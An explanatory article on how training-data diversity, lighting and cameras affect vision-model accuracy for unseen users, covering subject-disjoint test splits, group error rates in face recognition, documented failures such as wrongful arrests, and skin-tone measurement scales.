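# Training-data diversity for vision models used by new people: skin tone, lighting, cameras and fairness

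## Why a vision model can fail on new users

The training-data diversity of a computer vision model is the range of people, lighting conditions and cameras in the images it learns from. A vision model is a program that takes in images and outputs an answer, such as whether two photographs show the same person, where somebody is looking or which hand sign somebody is making. Developers collect images with known answers and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match those answers. The people in these images are the dataset's subjects, and one subject may supply thousands of images. Nearly everybody who later uses the model is an unseen user, someone who was not a subject in its training data.

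Developers use a training set of images to adjust a vision model and hold back other images as a test set. They use the error on the test set to predict the error in use. This prediction is reliable only if the test images differ from the training images in the ways that users' images will. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) bases its advice about medical prediction on this condition, which applies just as well to cameras.

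A distribution shift is a difference between the images in the training set and the images a model receives in use. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying such shifts, distinguishes two kinds. In domain generalization, the new images come from sources that were absent from training, such as another hospital or wildlife camera, and the aim is usually to keep the average error low. In subpopulation shift, every source was present in training but the proportions have changed, and the aim is usually to keep the error low on the source where it is highest. When a product spreads to new countries, its model will typically encounter both.

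For a model that looks at people, three things change with a new user.

- The person: face shape, age, glasses, hair, the build of the hands, habits of movement. Skin tone, the apparent colour of a person's skin, also varies, and it is distinct from race, ethnicity and ancestry (a later section covers the scales for measuring it).
- The light: its strength, direction and colour. These affect exposure, the amount of light the sensor records, which also depends on the lens aperture, the shutter time and the gain (electronic amplification).
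- The camera: its lens, resolution, noise and position. A camera at a fixed height looks down on a short person and up at a tall one.

Skin tone and lighting interact. Dark skin reflects less light than pale skin, so an exposure that suits a pale face in a dim room can leave a dark face almost black. Skin tone and lighting can also vary together by accident, a problem called confounding. If a team records all its darker-skinned subjects in a dim office and all its lighter-skinned subjects in a bright studio, nobody can tell from the errors whether skin tone or lighting caused them.

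### Random splits and subject-disjoint splits

Many datasets of people start as video. At 30 frames a second, a ten-second clip yields 300 images, most of them nearly identical to the frames next to them. If a developer pools the frames of every clip and draws 10% at random for the test set, about 99% of the test frames will have at least one adjacent frame in the training set. Both frames will show the same shirt, wall and wrist angle, so a model can score well on the test just by matching similar images.

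Deleting the near-copies would not be enough, because a model can also get the right answer by recognising the person. Saeb and colleagues show this with an imaginary study of Parkinson's disease. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2, and each person supplies ten recordings. If the recordings are split at random, the model trains on other recordings of every person it is tested on. It reaches 100% accuracy by learning to recognise the four people. For example, it learns that 0.4 means healthy because the only person who walks at that speed is healthy. If one whole person is left out of training at a time, the model gets the slow healthy walker wrong, because all the slow walkers left in the training data have the disease. It also gets the fast patient wrong, and accuracy falls to about 50%, no better than chance.

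The remedy is a subject-disjoint split, in which nobody appears in both the training set and the test set. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) explains that developers should assign each participant to one set before extracting any frames. Sometimes the reported proportions alone show that a split was not subject-disjoint. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (Varga, 2026) examines a drone system with over 99% accuracy on ten rescue gestures, which had six subjects and a random 90/10 split. One person in six is about 17% of the people, so a 10% test set drawn at random from everybody's frames had to contain people from the training set. The reported accuracy is therefore very little evidence of how well the system would recognize a new person's gestures.

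How much a random split overstates accuracy depends on the task. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that a network classifying hand signs in photographs scored 96.37% when the same signers appeared in the training and test sets, and 85.18% on six signers left out of the training set. Even 85% may be too high, because six is a small number and other images of those signers were used to choose the final model. In *Continuous Saudi Sign Language Recognition*, Elhassen, Al Khuzayem and colleagues (2025) measured a drop nearly twice as large, from 99.02% to 77.71%, on videos of whole sentences.

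A random split also hides the benefit of recruiting more people. Saeb and colleagues classified six everyday activities from phone motion sensors. Under random splits, the error was about 2% with two subjects and stayed there with thirty. Under subject-disjoint splits, it started at 27% and fell to between 7% and 9% as the number of subjects grew.

Putting different people in the training and test sets still doesn't test a model on new rooms or cameras. If every subject was recorded in the same laboratory, both sets share its lighting and camera. The Bangla network scored 76.25% on a different dataset, with new signers, cameras and conditions, while the same design scored 94.57% after retraining on that dataset. Some of that 18-point difference again comes from familiar signers, because the 94.57% is from a split that ignored identity, so it can't all be attributed to cameras and lighting.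 *Driver Distraction Identification with an Ensemble of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Eraqi, Saad and colleagues, 2019) reports a drop from 95.17% on random frames to 90.07% on new drivers, but the cars, times of day and lighting also changed, so the drop can't be attributed to the new drivers alone.

### Overall error and group error

A subject-disjoint test can still mislead if it yields only one number. Let a group be a set of people defined for measurement, for example by skin tone, ancestry, sex or age, and suppose that everybody belongs to exactly one group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the error over the whole population as a weighted average,

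$$E = \sum_g \gamma_g E_g$$

where $E_g$ is the error on group $g$ and $\gamma_g$ is that group's share of the users.

A model might have a 2% error rate on group A, which makes up 95% of users, and a 20% error rate on group B, which makes up the other 5%. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.9% + 1.0% = 2.9%, so the developer could truthfully advertise 97% accuracy. Yet people in B get a wrong answer one time in five, ten times as often as people in A, and B accounts for about a third of all errors. The difference between the two error rates, here 18 percentage points, is the performance gap.

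The groups' weights affect what developers choose to fix. Halving A's error would lower the overall error to 1.95%, while halving B's would lower it only to 2.4%. A team that watches the overall figure will therefore work on A, and halving A's error will make B's error twenty times A's instead of ten. The overall figure also changes with the mix of users. If B made up 30% of users, the same model would have an overall error of 7.4%. A test set with nobody from B would give 2%.

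A group's share of the users is separate from its allocation, which is its share of the training set. Allocation matters because it influences $E_g$ and developers can choose it.

### How a face system decides

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how face recognition works. A detector finds the face in each image, and a neural network turns the face into a feature vector, a list of numbers that relate to the person's identity. The network has no built-in list of people, and in use it mostly processes faces that were not in its training data. The system then compares two vectors and computes a similarity score, often cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.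 If the score reaches a set threshold, the system declares a match. It can make two kinds of error, and one can rise while the other falls.

A genuine comparison is between two images of the same person, and an impostor comparison is between images of two different people, even if neither is pretending to be someone else. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions of the two error rates. The false match rate is the fraction of impostor comparisons that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the fraction of genuine comparisons that score below it. On a phone, a false match lets a stranger in and a false non-match makes the owner try again. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common.

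A third measure, d-prime, describes how far apart the two sets of scores lie without reference to any threshold. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) defines it as

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_G - \mu_I|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_I^2)/2}}$$

where $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the mean and standard deviation of the genuine scores, and $\mu_I$ and $\sigma_I$ those of the impostor scores. A larger value means better separation, provided that both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve.

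Suppose that they do, that every standard deviation is 0.10, and that the threshold is 0.40 for everybody. Three invented groups might then look like this:

| Group | Mean impostor score | Mean genuine score | d-prime | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.70 | 6 | 0.135% | 0.135% |
| B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 5 | 2.3% | 0.135% |
| C | 0.20 | 0.80 | 6 | 2.3% | 0.003% |

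The system gives pairs of strangers slightly higher similarity scores in group B than in group A. The mean impostor score is only 0.10 higher, but this makes false matches about 17 times as frequent. Groups with equal d-primes can still be treated unequally. Group C has the same d-prime as group A but also has about 17 times as many false matches, because both of its score distributions are shifted upward by the same amount while the threshold is unchanged.

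If group B had its own threshold of 0.50, its false match rate would drop to group A's 0.135%, and its false non-match rate would rise to 2.3%. But Grother and colleagues point out that the vast majority of real systems apply one fixed threshold to everybody. Studies that compare groups at equal false match rates therefore use a different threshold for each group, which hardly any real systems do.

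Bell curves are also a poor guide to the strictest settings. At a false match rate of one in a million, the threshold depends on a handful of the most similar-looking pairs of strangers, and the mean and spread of the scores reveal little about those pairs. If test subjects also appear in the training data, the threshold comes out too low, because training pushes the vectors of different training subjects apart and pairs of them seldom produce a high impostor score. When Dai and colleagues removed the overlapping people from one test set without changing the model, the false non-match rate at this false match rate rose 13.9-fold. Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect.

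### Three causes of a performance gap

A vision model can perform worse for some groups because it was trained on too few examples of them, because it receives worse images of them, or because the task is physically harder for them. These problems have different remedies, so choosing one depends on knowing the cause.

The most familiar explanation is that the training set has too few examples from a group. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that models often do badly on such groups. Part of the reason is again that training usually lowers a weighted average of the error over the training set, and a group with a 1% allocation contributes only about 1% of that average. A handful of subjects also covers little of the variety within a group. In a face system, this can shift the group's scores, as with group B, even when every photograph is good. The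 remedy is to add more subjects from the group. The scaling law for group error, covered later, describes how quickly the error then falls.

A model can also fail because the images are poor, though it might work well on good photographs of the same people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page that summarises the institute's tests, gives two examples of problems that raise false non-matches. One is under-exposure of dark skin or over-exposure of fair skin. The other is a camera that isn't adjusted for very tall or very short people, so it views their faces at an angle. Better lighting, exposure and mounting address these problems directly. Training on dim images may help a model cope with them, but areas the sensor recorded as solid black contain no detail to learn from.

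In some tasks, even a good image carries less of the necessary information for some people than for others. Identical twins are the extreme case in face recognition. NIST attributes false matches primarily to anatomical similarity, which persists even in pristine images. A camera that estimates pulse from faint colour changes in the skin can get a weaker signal from darker skin, because melanin absorbs part of the light that carries it. More training data may help a model use the available signal, but it cannot make the signal stronger. Rolf and colleagues warn that when a system fails a group because of what it measures, collecting more data is unlikely to be enough without some other change.

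Developers cannot tell from the size of a gap what caused it, so they have to change one thing at a time. They can photograph the same people again in better light and run the same model, or keep the camera and lighting the same and retrain with more subjects from the group. A gap that remains after both tests probably has a physical cause, at least in part, but the new subjects may also have been too few or too similar.

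## Face systems that failed on under-represented people

The best-known study of a performance gap is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs that classify a face as male or female. They first examined two benchmarks, which are shared test sets that developers use to compare their systems. They labelled the people in each by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical scale of how skin reacts to sunlight, counting types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark for face recognition, and 86.2% of Adience, a collection for classifying age and sex. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience. A program that misclassified every darker-skinned woman in IJB-A and nobody else would have scored 95.6%.

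Buolamwini and Gebru built a test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and together their members cover both ends of the skin-type scale. Darker-skinned people make up 46% of the set and darker-skinned women 21%. In official portraits, politicians usually face the camera in fairly even light, so pose and lighting vary less than in photographs from the web.

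In 2017 they ran the portraits through commercial classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The last column below gives the classifiers' new error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Classifier | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, 2018 |
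|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Random guessing would have an error rate of about 50%, so two of the three classifiers had error rates on darker-skinned women that were closer to guessing than to their own error rates on lighter-skinned men. Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men. Its errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women, and separate averages for skin type and for sex would have made that harder to see.

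Most of the darker-skinned politicians were African and most of the lighter-skinned ones were European, so if the African parliaments had published worse photographs, that alone could have produced a gap. But the South African members varied widely in skin type, and the classifiers still did worst on darker-skinned women in that group.

All three companies in the first study had released new versions by the second test. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% on darker-skinned women, so industry-wide progress probably doesn't explain why the other three improved. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), a policy report, attributes Microsoft's improvement to better-balanced data. Microsoft collected new images with attention to skin tone, sex and age, but it revised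 its classifier at the same time, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed. The second test also reused the first test's portraits, which the companies knew about by then.

### NIST's 2019 test of face recognition

Classifying a photograph as male or female is a different task from deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Grother and colleagues noted that people had widely cited results on gender classification as evidence against face recognition. They measured recognition directly by running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, all from US government files.

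The researchers used four collections of photographs. The police mugshots, visa photographs and photographs from applications for immigration benefits mostly meet official portrait standards. The fourth collection shows travellers at border crossings, where staff have little time and limited control over the surroundings. Only the mugshots came with race labels. For the other three collections, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute for race and kept to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

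False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In the application photographs, they were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. In the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians, and also high for Black and Asian people. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and children and older people had more than middle-aged people.

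False non-match rates varied much less, usually by a factor well below 3, and the ranking of the groups depended on the type of photograph. In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest rate. In the border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean tended to have higher rates, especially if they were older. Grother and colleagues link this reversal to image quality, because police use a set-up meant to take good pictures of people of every race and border cameras do not. They caution that the time between a person's two mugshots may have differed between groups, and ageing strongly affects false non-matches.

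In the mugshots, Black Americans had more false matches than white Americans but no more false non-matches. The hypothetical group C in the previous section had the same pattern, so the higher false match rate does not prove that the algorithms were worse at telling Black people apart.

The researchers also used 1.6 million mugshots to test algorithms that search a database for a face. In a search, a false positive is a wrong person whose score reaches the threshold. Many of the algorithms had their highest rate of false positives for Black women. But NIST reported that the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate. The researchers could not detect any difference in false positives between groups for the French company Idemia. The same was true of an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, which was the most accurate in the test on many measures.

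This finding does not directly apply to comparisons of two photographs. A search algorithm could use its database of faces to, for example, lower the scores of a face that resembles an unusual number of strangers. A phone that compares its owner's stored picture with the face in front of it has no such database. The link between accuracy and small gaps in false non-match rates is partly arithmetic. If every group's error rate is below 0.5%, no two groups can differ by more than half a percentage point, though one group's rate could still be several times another's.

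### Why false matches occur in good photographs

Poor images cause more false non-matches, but false matches occur even between excellent photographs. NIST lists under-representation in the training images as one possible reason an algorithm scores pairs of strangers in one group as more similar than pairs in another.

Developers train these networks to give a high similarity score to two images of the same person and a low score to two images of different people. With thousands of white people in the training set, the network has to learn the details that distinguish one white face from another. The Federation of American Scientists' report describes the opposite extreme, a training set with only one Black person. The network could identify that person by dark skin alone, and it would never be trained to give two different Black people a low score. It could then give two Black strangers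 a high similarity score, however good their photographs were.

NIST's best evidence for this explanation comes from algorithms developed in China. Several of them had low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces, while most other algorithms had higher rates on East Asian faces than on white faces in the same photographs. If East Asian faces were inherently harder to tell apart, the Chinese algorithms should also have had high false match rates on them. Patrick Grother, the study's lead author, called the result "an encouraging sign" that more diverse training data could make results more equitable.

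This evidence is still indirect. NIST did not know what data the developers had trained on, so it used their location as a stand-in. Chinese developers have presumably trained on more East Asian faces, but they may also have tested more on them and kept the designs that did well. NIST did not retrain any algorithm or try to relate the errors to skin tone. A later section covers experiments in which researchers changed only the training data.

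### The gaps in NIST's current tests

NIST continues to run these tests, and the algorithms have improved. The Federation of American Scientists reports that, on good frontal photographs, the best false non-match rate fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025, to 0.13%. But the differences in false match rates between demographic groups are still large.

NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 0.003%, or about one in 33,000. It then computes the rate separately for 50 groups that combine five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. For the top-performing algorithm in March 2025, the rate was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Before rounding, the women's rate was 358 times the men's.

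Even the men's rate was about twice the overall target, probably because each group's rate comes from pairs of strangers of the same sex, age band and region, who look more alike than strangers picked at random. Grother and colleagues cite a US Department of Homeland Security study in which pairing people by age, sex and race raised the false match rate about a hundredfold. A system's advertised rate can therefore greatly understate the chance that it accepts an impostor who resembles the owner.

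The ratio of 358 comes from the two most extreme groups out of 50. Broader groups differ less. For the same algorithm, West Africans had about 17 times the false match rate of Eastern Europeans when NIST averaged over age and sex. Across the ten best algorithms, the averages were:

- 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans
- 4.6 times as many for women as for men
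- 2.9 times as many for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35.

Problems in the test data may account for part of these ratios. If a visa office files a photograph under the wrong name, two pictures of one person will count as pictures of two people, and a correct match between them will count as a false one. Such mistakes, like particular cameras and lighting, may be more common in some countries than in others. The narrowest groups also have the fewest photographs, and dividing one uncertain rate by another makes the result more uncertain. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation's researchers that in practice his company finds differences between racial groups of a factor of about 1.5. Klare made this remark privately and his company sells the technology, but the remark is a reason not to treat 358 as a typical figure for systems in use.

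The top-performing algorithm could have such a large gap because developers compete in NIST's tests mainly on their overall false non-match rate, as Grother and colleagues observed in 2019. An algorithm can therefore rank first even if its false matches are spread very unevenly. The Federation's researchers looked for a trend in the 20 most accurate systems and found eight companies that had submitted at least four versions. The ratios for region, sex and age all tended to fall over successive versions from Toshiba, Idemia and the US company ROC. They rose for SenseTime, a Chinese company, and the other four had mixed results. High accuracy evidently doesn't require large gaps, though the companies that reduced them did not disclose whether they had used new data, a new training method or something else. Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic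 disparities* (September 2026) that the differences persisted in NIST's latest results.

NIST now also publishes results by group for database searches. It uses good portraits from visa-type applications to search a database of border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 people. It measures the false alarm rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return somebody. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives examples of how widely results vary. In one, East Asian women had about 200 times as many false alarms as Eastern European women. In another, West African women had about 19 times as many. In a third, no group had more than three times as many.

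These ratios depend partly on who is in the database, because each additional person is another chance of a false alarm. The database has 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If an algorithm compares the new face with every stored face, and false alarms are rare and always involve two people from the same group, East Asian women have 3.4 times as many chances of a false alarm as Eastern European women. Their false-alarm rate per comparison is then about 60 times as high (200 ÷ 3.4). West African women have only 0.38 times as many chances as Eastern European women, so their rate per comparison is about 50 times as high (19 ÷ 0.38). If the database had equal numbers from each group, the ratios for East Asian and West African women would be much closer together than 200 and 19.

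### Skin tones in CelebA and VGGFace2

Companies seldom disclose their training data, but academic researchers mostly use public collections that others can examine. Two of the most popular are CelebA, with about 200,000 images, and VGGFace2, with more than three million. Both contain photographs of well-known people taken from the web, so the mix of faces reflects who is famous and often photographed.

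Matias, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Dataset and Benchmark for Skin Tone Classification in the Wild*, estimated the skin tones in eight face datasets, including CelebA and VGGFace2. They used SkinToneNet, a network they trained to classify faces by the ten tones of the Monk scale, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). None of the datasets had a significant share of tones 6 to 10. Only FACET, FairFace and FERET had a reliable share of tones 3 to 5, so CelebA and VGGFace2 must consist largely of faces with tones 1 and 2.

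FACET and FairFace are on this list even though their makers designed them to measure fairness. A test set with hardly any people in the darkest five tones cannot give a dependable error rate for people with those tones. IJB-A had the same problem with darker-skinned women. When Matias and colleagues assembled training images for SkinToneNet, they found only one open dataset, CASIA-Face-Africa, with people in tones 7 to 10.

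The counts are approximate because SkinToneNet makes many small errors. On people who were not in its training data, it chose the exact tone 43% of the time and came within one tone 87% of the time. Human annotators agreed with one another about as often, at 39% and 88%. Errors of one tone would put some people on the wrong side of the boundary between tones 5 and 6, but they could not hide a large group in tones 8 to 10. Larger errors could, and on another dataset, Casual Conversations v2, SkinToneNet was off by more than one tone for 29% of images. The audit also left out images in which a separate program failed to find a face. If that program failed more often on dark faces, the audit would have undercounted them.

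With these reservations, the public collections appear to have the same skew that Buolamwini and Gebru found in 2018. The two sets of percentages are not directly comparable, because the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales divide skin tones differently. A skew in CelebA or VGGFace2 also does not explain the errors of any particular commercial product, because its developer may have trained it on other images.

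### Failures in use

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of US stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The system sent alerts to employees, who followed customers, searched them or called the police. In one case they searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, found that the system produced thousands of false matches, at higher rates in stores that mainly served Black and Asian communities. In 2023 the FTC banned Rite Aid from using the technology in its stores for five years.

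The higher rates fit the pattern in NIST's tests, but training data is only a suspected cause. The FTC documented several other causes. Rite Aid put low-quality photographs in its database, did not test the system's accuracy before or after installing it, and did not tell staff that alerts could be wrong. It also placed the system mainly in non-white neighbourhoods, so customers there would have suffered most of the errors even if the algorithm's error rates had been equal for everyone.

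In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition service to compare photographs of members of Congress with a database of mugshots. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members, a disproportionate number of them people of colour. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, when the documentation recommended 99% for police work. It also argued that if the mugshots included disproportionately many people of colour, members of colour would have had more chances of a false match. This is the same effect as in NIST's unequal database, and the ACLU's test could not separate it from an effect of the training data, so a dataset cause is again only suspected. The ACLU's reply about the threshold is still reasonable, because many customers will leave the default setting unchanged.

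The photo checker in Britain's online passport service assesses whether a picture meets the passport rules, for example whether the eyes are open and the mouth is closed, but doesn't identify the person. In 2020 BBC News submitted photographs of more than 1,000 politicians to the checker for its article *UK passport photo checker shows bias against dark-skinned women*. The checker rated the photographs as poor quality for 22% of darker-skinned women, 14% of lighter-skinned women, 15% of darker-skinned men and 9% of lighter-skinned men. The Home Office, which is responsible for the service, had known from its own trials that people with very dark or very light skin had difficulty getting a photograph accepted, but launched the service because it considered the overall performance good enough. The BBC's test did not establish the cause of the gap, which could be the checker's training images,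 the exposure of the photographs or the passport rules.

The most serious cases are wrongful arrests. According to the Federation of American Scientists, police in the United States had arrested the wrong person after a false match in at least nine documented cases by March 2026, and most of those arrested were Black. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft based on a surveillance video in which a shadow obscured the thief's face. They had no witness, so they showed the video to an employee of the shop's insurer, who picked Williams out of a set of photographs. They did not check his alibi. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault after police ran a face recognition search on a grainy picture of a man in a hood. Police later admitted that they had improperly steered the victim towards identifying him.

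New York's police department has stricter rules. A specialist unit checks the image and reviews the matches, and investigators may treat a match only as a lead. Yet its officers arrested Trevis Williams after the software returned him as a possible match and the victim picked him out of a photo line-up. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described. A witness's choice from such a line-up doesn't independently confirm the match, because the software has already selected somebody who resembles the culprit.

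In these arrests, too, the dataset is a suspected cause, not a proven one. NIST's results make it plausible that the algorithms return false matches more often for Black people, and mugshot databases may also contain a disproportionate number of Black people. But the pictures were so poor that even a well-trained algorithm could have failed, and white people are misidentified too. Police jailed a white grandmother from Tennessee for nearly six months over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

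The way police search a database also limits what better training data could do. In many investigations the operator sets no similarity threshold, and the algorithm returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, for a person to review. Grother and colleagues point out that when the person being searched for isn't in the database, every such search produces a list of innocent people, whatever their group. More varied training data could change who is on that list and how closely they resemble the culprit, but everyone on it would still be innocent.

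## Measuring skin tone

To check whether its dataset includes varied skin tones, a team can measure either the skin itself or its appearance in photographs. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) measures appearance, because that is what a vision model receives. But the same person can look pale in one picture and dark in the next, so a team that wants to know the skin tones of the people it has recruited needs to measure the skin itself.

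### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

In 1975 Thomas Fitzpatrick sorted white patients into four types by how their skin reacts to sunlight, to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light for treating skin disorders. The scale gained types V and VI, for darker skin, in 1988. A person's type depends on their answer to a question about burning and tanning. Type I always burns and never tans, type IV burns minimally and always tans to a moderate brown, and type VI never burns and is deeply pigmented.

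Self-reported Fitzpatrick types are a poor guide to skin colour. In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) asked 345 people for their type and measured their faces with a colorimeter, a hand-held instrument that lights a small patch of skin and records its colour. Type explained 48% of the variation in measured lightness, while whether the person identified as Black or white explained 72%. Within each of those two groups, type and lightness were only weakly related. Like most vision researchers who use the scale, Buolamwini and Gebru assigned types by looking at photographs instead of asking their subjects. Howard and colleagues argue that such labels are not Fitzpatrick types.

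Researchers who had used the scale to test wearable heart-rate sensors defended it in a published *Reply* to critics, arguing that several studies in diverse populations had found visual assessments of skin tone to correlate with instrument readings. They accepted that the six types are only an order, with no fixed distance between neighbours. Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, also found a strong correlation, with a magnitude of 0.88, between self-reported type and a colorimeter reading in 52 people. But they had specifically recruited people with very light or very dark skin, which tends to produce a higher correlation. The scale can separate the palest people from the darkest, but it is unreliable in between.

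The Monk scale has ten tones and describes colour directly. The sociologist Ellis Monk developed it with Google, which released it in 2022. An annotator compares a person with ten coloured spheres, or with flat swatches of the same colours, and picks the closest. Ten is a compromise, because long scales are hard to use. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025), two raters examined the same patients in a clinic. Their agreement, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 with the Monk scale. With a commercial guide of 138 swatches, it was 0.45 for depth of colour and 0.37 for undertone.

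The Monk scale's main weakness is that nobody has published how its ten colours were chosen. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2024) compared the swatches with colorimeter readings and found that they did not match real skin, especially the lighter ones. It proposes a rival ten-colour scale based on 2,517 facial measurements. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) adds that the Monk reference colours come from uncalibrated lighting, which is a problem for any program that matches skin to them numerically.

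### The individual typology angle

Colorimeters usually report colour in CIELAB, a system of three numbers designed to follow human perception. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The number a* runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b* runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Among the people Cook and colleagues measured, L* ranged from about 30 to 70. The individual typology angle, or ITA, combines two of the three numbers into one:

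$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

The factor 180/π converts the result from radians to degrees, and a higher angle means lighter skin. For a light skin colour with L* = 65 and b* = 15, the fraction is 15/15 = 1 and the ITA is 45°. For a dark skin colour with L* = 35 and the same b*, the fraction is −15/15 = −1 and the ITA is −45°. Researchers often treat angles above 28° as equivalent to Fitzpatrick types I to III.

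ITA shares some of the Fitzpatrick scale's history, since its developers were studying how white skin tans. It leaves out a*, so it ignores redness. Cook and colleagues also object that the fixed lightness reference of 50 has no theoretical basis. The choice of reference matters because the angle changes fastest near that value. If b* is 15, one unit of lightness changes the ITA by 3.8° around L* = 50, but by only 1.9° around 35 or 65.

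Different instruments can give different readings of the same person's skin. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues measured each person's forehead with two commercial devices. Each device gave nearly the same result when a measurement was repeated, but one gave an ITA that was on average 35.73° lower than the other's. In the most extreme case, a person who reported having the lightest Fitzpatrick type received an ITA of −32°, which corresponds to the darkest type. The choice of device can therefore determine whether a dataset meets a target, such as the requirement in draft US guidelines for testing pulse oximeters that at least 12.5% of participants have an ITA below −50°. A team that reports ITA should name the instrument and use the same one throughout.

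### Adding hue

Suppose that two people both have L* = 55 and b* = 15, but one has an a* of 15 and the other an a* of 8. They have the same ITA, although the first person's skin is visibly redder. Thong and colleagues propose describing skin by its lightness L* and its hue angle:

$$h^* = \arctan\left(\frac{b^*}{a^*}\right)$$

A hue angle of 0° is red and 90° is yellow, so the first person's hue angle is 45° and the second's is 62°. Thong and colleagues give ageing as a reason to record hue, since Asian skin tends to become darker and yellower with age, while white skin becomes darker and redder. A light-to-dark scale would show only that both become darker. Thong and colleagues use L* instead of ITA to measure lightness because ITA and hue are both calculated from b* and would overlap.

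One study counted a face as light if its lightness (L*) was above 60 and as yellow if its hue angle was above 55°. In two popular collections of web portraits, faces that were both dark and yellow made up only 6.3% and 4.7% of the images. The study then tested several models for differences by hue.

- Twitter's tool for cropping pictures had to choose between two faces in 22,500 pairings. Its preferences corresponded to a 61% chance of keeping a light face over a dark one, and a 58% chance of keeping a red face over a yellow one.
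- Three face recognition models were about one percentage point less accurate or less on yellower skin. The test had only 1,000 pairs of images, so this is a difference of a few pairs.
- When Thong and colleagues used an image generator to make faces redder, Microsoft's smile detector became much worse on people who weren't smiling. Its accuracy on them fell from 80.8% to 69.8%, because it labelled more of them as smiling.

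The smile result is the most striking. It is also the closest to a controlled experiment, because the same faces appear with different hues. But image generators can accidentally alter other features, and those changes may explain some of the drop.

Researchers choose cut-offs like these. *TrustSkin* (2025) also uses lightness and hue, but counts skin as dark below an L* of 37 and light above 67. A face with an L* of 50 is medium in *TrustSkin* but dark under the other scheme, so two teams can report different shares of dark skin for identical images. Publishing the full distribution of L* and h* avoids this problem.

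### How photographs distort the measurement

The amount of light reaching the sensor affects L*. The colour of the lamp and the camera's white balance, which is meant to correct for that colour, both affect a* and b*. The table shows the light and dark skin colours from the ITA example under two invented distortions.

| What the image records | ITA of the light skin | ITA of the dark skin |
|---|---|---|
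| True colour | 45° | −45° |
| L* too low by 10 (under-exposure) | 18° | −59° |
| b* too high by 10 (uncorrected yellow lamp) | 31° | −31° |

Underexposure moves the light-skinned person below the 28° boundary and into the "dark" category. The yellow lamp brings the two people's angles closer together, making the light-skinned person seem darker and the other lighter, even though neither person's L* has changed.

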